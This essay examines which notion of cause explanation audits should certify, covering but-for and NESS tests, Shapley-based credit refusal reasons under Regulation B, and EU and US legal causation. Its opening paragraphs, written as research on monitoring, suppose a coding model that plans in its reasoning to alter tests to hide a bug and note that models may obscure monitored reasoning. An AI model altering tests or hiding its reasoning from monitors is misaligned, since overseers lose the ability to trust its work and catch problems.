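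The reply is mistaken because a sentence can be informative without making a difference to what the model does. Suppose a model that writes software says twice in its reasoning, once early and once later, that it will alter the tests to hide a bug. Deleting either sentence may change nothing, but a monitor who reads either one still learns what the model is about to do. Even a sentence with no effect can be a good warning, as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that reasoning can remain useful for monitoring even when it doesn't match the model's internal computation.

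The reply is right about anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing its reasoning, because correcting one of two redundant steps won't change what the model does. The reply also identifies a weakness in using redundant and idle steps as warnings, since a model could stop writing them and behave exactly as before. A model that needs to write a step to complete a task can't drop it as easily. Pan and Pan cite evidence that training against monitored reasoning can encourage models to obscure it. Steps the model doesn't need seem likely to disappear first.

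Training models on scores based on necessity could speed this up. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting one of its steps changes the answer and penalising it when the answer stays the same. That would discourage the model from calculating 15% of 80 a second way to check its work. It would also discourage the software-writing model from mentioning its plan twice, so a monitor who missed the first mention might not learn of the plan.

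## Which notion of cause should an explanation audit certify?

People use explanations for different purposes, so it is hard to choose one kind of cause for every audit to certify. A monitor predicting a model's behavior can learn from a redundant step of reasoning, but an engineer gains nothing by correcting that step alone. There are at least four options. Auditors could keep using but-for tests but run more of them, certify whatever contributed under the NESS test, certify actual causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense, or choose the kind of cause based on how the explanation will be used.

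Mueller defends the first option, arguing that counterfactual tests are good enough for neural networks if researchers interpret them properly, vary them and change several components together. He also considers rival theories. One holds that a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, as a billiard ball passes on momentum, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a modern language model. Another treats a cause as whatever shortens the description of the effect, which may pick out variables that describe the output without producing it. Mueller also doubts theories based on rules under which certain causes always lead to certain effects, because he thinks they make it hard to distinguish causes from strong correlations. NESS is one of these theories, but the objection has less force when an auditor can read the network's equations.

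Mueller's proposal is close to the Halpern–Pearl definition, since both are counterfactual tests that combine interventions. The definition adds a rule for interpreting the combinations. In the toy backup model, turning off $A_1$ and $A_2$ together turns off the output, and a tester without such a rule might name both as causes. NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition also agree in models where turning a component on never turns off anything after it. The main disagreement is therefore whether an audit should certify the components that made a difference or those that contributed.

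Shanklin and colleagues think the answer depends on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. We can apply their approach to the toy models by matching each test to a question a user might ask.

| User's question | Test | Both needed | Either enough | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which single change would alter the output? | But-for | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | None | None |
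| What contributed to it? | NESS, or part of an actual cause | Both | Both | $A_1$ |
| What would reproduce it? | Smallest sufficient set | Both together | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | $A_1$ or $A_2$ |
| What would prevent it? | Smallest set of removals | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | Both together | Both together |

The last two columns differ only in what contributed. Someone who wants to know what happened needs to know whether $A_2$ was a second cause or an idle backup, but the distinction doesn't matter for just reproducing or preventing the output.

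If the notion of cause to be tested depends on the explanation's use, a developer whose explanation fails one test could say afterwards that it was meant for a different use. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. The use should be settled before testing, preferably by someone other than the developer. The law has partly settled it for explanations in consumer credit.

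### What is a principal reason for refusing credit?

When a US lender refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to the "principal reasons". Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act introduced this requirement in 1976, and Regulation B implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*.

Under that interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and must cite every factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding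 that the period was too short. The rules don't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

These requirements still apply to machine learning. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB clarified in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons covers complex algorithms. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty to notify applicants and its official interpretation remain.

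The official interpretation also covers a case much like the early and late fires. Some lenders first score an application and then have a person review it. If the score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the applicant passes the scoring but the reviewer refuses her, the reasons must come from the review, even if the score used the same factors.

Suppose an applicant fails the scoring stage because she is using most of her available credit. If she had passed, the reviewer would have refused her because of gaps in her employment. Correcting either problem alone would still leave her without a loan, so neither passes the but-for test. The lender's notice must still cite her use of credit and not the employment gaps, because the review never took place. An auditor checking the notice has to know which stage produced the refusal.

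Shanklin and colleagues' framework can't represent that check because it evaluates explanations using only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They are right that the use should guide the choice of test, but this use requires a test outside their framework.

### How a bank procedure ranks the reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons when a model predicts an applicant's risk of default. They explain in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the task is straightforward when each factor adds separately to the prediction but difficult when factors interact. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

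The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can explain to an applicant. It then compares the applicant, $x$, with an approved reference applicant, $r$. For any set of factors $S$, let

$$v(S) = s(x_S, r_{-S}) - s(r),$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of default, a measure of risk that rises with the probability. The factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. Each factor's Shapley value is its average contribution to this difference, and the values add up exactly to the gap between the two applicants. The factors with the largest values become the principal reasons.

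Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this ranking may not serve the applicant well. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) raise her log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (falling behind on payments) adds 3 by itself, and credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries.

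But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice would. If the lender's figure for her utilisation were wrong, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this example but fail in another. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither factor any credit. We can compare the two cases by giving both penalties the same size.

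| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Fall if corrected alone, penalty requires both | Fall if corrected alone, either triggers penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values divide the penalty so that the total is always 9.5, the amount by which the applicant is above the reference. The individual effects add up to 13.5 when the penalty requires both factors, because they count it twice, and to only 5.5 when either factor alone is enough to trigger it, because they don't count it at all.

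But an applicant cares more about the refusal than the arithmetic. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference. If the penalty requires both her history and her utilisation, correcting either one brings her down to 5.5, and she gets the loan. Correcting her delinquency leaves her at 6.5, and correcting her inquiries leaves her at 7. The notice therefore lists two factors whose correction alone would not have changed the decision and omits two whose correction would have.

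If either factor alone triggers the penalty, she would have to correct both her history and her utilisation, or both her delinquency and her inquiries.

All four factors pass the NESS test in both cases, so the test shows that each contributed but doesn't rank them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does distinguish them in the first case, where it is 1 for history and utilisation, which can each change the decision alone, and 1/2 for the other two. In the second case it is 1/2 for all four. The measure doesn't account for how easily she can change each factor. She may be able to pay down a balance within a month, but a short credit history takes years to fix.

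The lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors. A lender whose model has dozens of factors still has to rank them, and the ranking depends on how it groups them. If this lender combined history and utilisation into one factor called "credit record", that factor would have a value of 4 and come first, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

A broad factor can also hide the information an applicant needs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a high value for revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a large balance or a low limit.

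Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't determine how to treat interacting factors. One purpose of the notice is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications, which is a reason to name factors whose correction would make a large difference. Another is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions.

The second purpose favours contribution. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant is a woman or has a short credit history, and a woman with a short history applies. Changing her sex alone would not remove the penalty, so a notice based on single changes would leave out the discriminatory factor, whereas one based on NESS would include it. One short list may not serve both purposes. It would be better to list only the factors that contributed, and then state which corrections would have changed the decision.

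### Which applicant should the refused one be compared with?

The choice of reference can change the leading reason even when factors don't interact. Suppose each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.05 to the log-odds and each year of credit history subtracts 0.4. The refused applicant has 90% utilisation and a two-year history.

| Reference applicant | Utilisation | Credit history | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of history |
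|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 10% | 15 years | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Just good enough | 50% | 5 years | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The main reason is her short history in the first comparison and her high utilisation in the second. Both calculations are correct. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* observes that contributions can add up exactly without showing that the lender chose the right reference.

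Regulation B allows more than one choice. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be taken over applicants who just passed or did slightly better, or over all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to either. Lenders using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and still comply.

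Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where she fell short of the standard, not how she compares with the best customers. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, including the point on the threshold closest to the applicant, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

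The argument for a nearby reference is persuasive, and it resembles the negligence rule that corrects the defendant's conduct only as far as the law requires. But many applicants can be close to the threshold, and comparisons with them may give different reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the contributions over several passing applicants. An auditor could also report how often the leading reason changes from one reference applicant to another.

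### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Sometimes nobody can establish which of several possible causes produced an outcome. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove which gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he was not responsible.

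Only one hunter caused the eye injury, whereas both of the merged fires were causes. The court decided who should lose if the evidence couldn't show which hunter it was, without finding that both had caused the injury. It thought it unfair to leave an innocent victim with the impossible task of proving this when both hunters had been careless.

An auditor who has only removal results similarly cannot tell whether $A_2$ was idle. The developer can usually look this up, so it is reasonable to make the developer prove that $A_2$ did nothing. Until then, the auditor should list $A_2$ as a possible cause, not a confirmed one, since an auditor, unlike a court, can leave the question open.

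*Inferring Causation* (Dietrich, 2025) explains that Australian courts may infer causation from increased risk when the defendant's negligence significantly raised the risk of exactly the kind of harm that occurred and no other explanation is plausible. This is a poor model for auditing a neural network, because redundancy in the network often provides another plausible explanation. Judges also rely on common experience, such as knowing how people slip on wet floors, but nobody has comparable experience of attention heads.

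The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, uses presumptions to help people harmed by defective products, including software. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

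A manufacturer might try to rebut the presumption by removing the defective component and showing that the output stays the same. That would be weak evidence, because a second cause or a backup could have produced the same output.

Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that the directive mainly helps people find out whether a company complied with technical standards. He thinks a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system reached the harmful output. His criticism seems justified, because compliance records can show that a company skipped a required test without showing whether the resulting fault contributed to the harm.

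### What must an explanation contain under EU law?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. But the information the credit assessment company gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

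The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and had to let her see which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

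This last suggestion is close to a but-for test, so when two problems were each enough for a refusal, the company should also describe the change that fixes both. The phrase "actually applied" also suggests that a list of changes is not always enough, because two companies could refuse the same people by different procedures.

The judgment may help auditors get the access they need. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator could therefore examine values inside the model that the company would not publish.

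The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides another right. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It is unclear from that phrase whether a main element must be a factor that contributed to the decision or one that would have changed the decision had it been different.

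It is unclear whether people can use this right in December 2026. The EU AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026 under its amended *Article 113*, which doesn't list Article 86 as an exception. But the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, don't apply until 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement covers credit assessment. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies, and a lender could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk, but neither argument affects the GDPR right.

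### What should an auditor report when the tests disagree?

An auditor should certify a specific claim, not an explanation in general. "The model refused her a loan because of her credit history" could mean that her history contributed to the refusal, that it was enough by itself, or that a longer history would have got her the loan. The auditor has no specific claim to certify until the developer says which of these the explanation means.

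When an explanation claims to report what produced an output, contribution is the right default test, because a faithful explanation reports the factors that contributed to the output. The auditor should list the results of the other tests separately. For the applicant whose penalty either factor could trigger, the report might look like this.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision explained | Refusal, with log-odds more than 6 above the reference |
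| Reference | An approved applicant whose log-odds are 6 below the refusal limit |
| Factors that contributed | History, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries |
| Single corrections that would change the decision | None |
| Smallest joint corrections | History and utilisation, or delinquency and inquiries |

Combining these findings into one score would hide what the applicant needs to know. The disagreement between them shows that several factors contributed but none was necessary.

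For components inside a network, the auditor should list idle backups separately from causes. If the auditor can't tell whether a component is a cause or an idle backup, they should explain in the report what evidence would settle the question.

Negative results need more detail than positive ones. Others can check the claim "We found no effect from removing any one or two of these 26 heads", but "the other heads were not causes" claims more than that test supports. It would also help to know how well the method detects redundancy. Mueller suggests building redundant causes and backups into small networks, then developing methods that can find them. An auditor could report the method's results on such networks alongside its results on the real one.

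This approach takes a lot of resources, and some users don't need it. An engineer who only wants to stop a failure needs a set of changes that prevents it and doesn't need to know what contributed to it. The audit can then certify that the changes work, but not that they identify the original cause.

### Does legal causation answer a different question?

A researcher might object that courts look for causes to assign blame and compensation, and that people who study mechanisms have neither aim and so no reason to accept the courts' conclusions. Whether this is right depends partly on the purpose of the law's causal requirement. Moore describes two main views of that purpose in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

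Legal economists think liability should give people incentives to prevent harm efficiently. On this view, the best person to hold liable may be whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, even if someone else caused it. Many economists therefore treat anything that raised the probability of the harm as a "cause". If they are right, the objection succeeds, because the legal use of the word serves the law's own purposes.

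The other view is that tort law exists to make people repair harm they wrongfully caused, and criminal law to punish people who culpably caused harm. Moore argues that both aims depend on who really caused the harm, so the law has to use the same causal relation that philosophers and scientists study, rather than invent a separate one for assigning blame and compensation.

But this reply gives legal verdicts only limited authority. If legal rulings are meant to track real causation, a court can be wrong, and scientific evidence can show that it was. Judges' decisions are then useful as considered judgments about hard cases, made by people with no philosophical theory to defend. A researcher can use the merged-fires case to show that a score is faulty without treating a court's decision as binding.

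Some legal decisions about causation clearly serve other aims. Moore describes an old rule under which a railroad whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the houses the sparks ignited directly. Fire spreads from one house to the next by the same physical process, but the rule protected a growing industry from ruinous claims. An audit should not adopt this rule, or the exception in *Kingston* that would have excused the railroad in that case if lightning had started the other fire.

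The distinction between merged and successive fires, by contrast, depends on whether the second fire burned the house, so we could make it without caring who pays damages. It also matters for a mechanism, because a component that was active in the run did something different from one that was idle.

The economists' view has a parallel in model editing. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the places causal tests identify in a model are not reliably the best places to edit it. The best place to fix a problem may not be its cause, just as the person who can prevent an accident most cheaply may not be the one who caused it, so an engineer choosing where to edit has to compare the possible edits directly.

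The legal comparison is also limited because a court explains one event, usually after a claimant has named a defendant and a wrongful act. Much research on mechanisms instead asks how a model performs a task across many inputs. $A_2$ may be an idle backup on one prompt and produce the output alone on another. A circuit meant to describe the task should then include $A_2$, even though an explanation of the output on the first prompt should leave it out. So tests modelled on cause-in-fact are better suited to certifying explanations of particular outputs than general accounts of how a model works.
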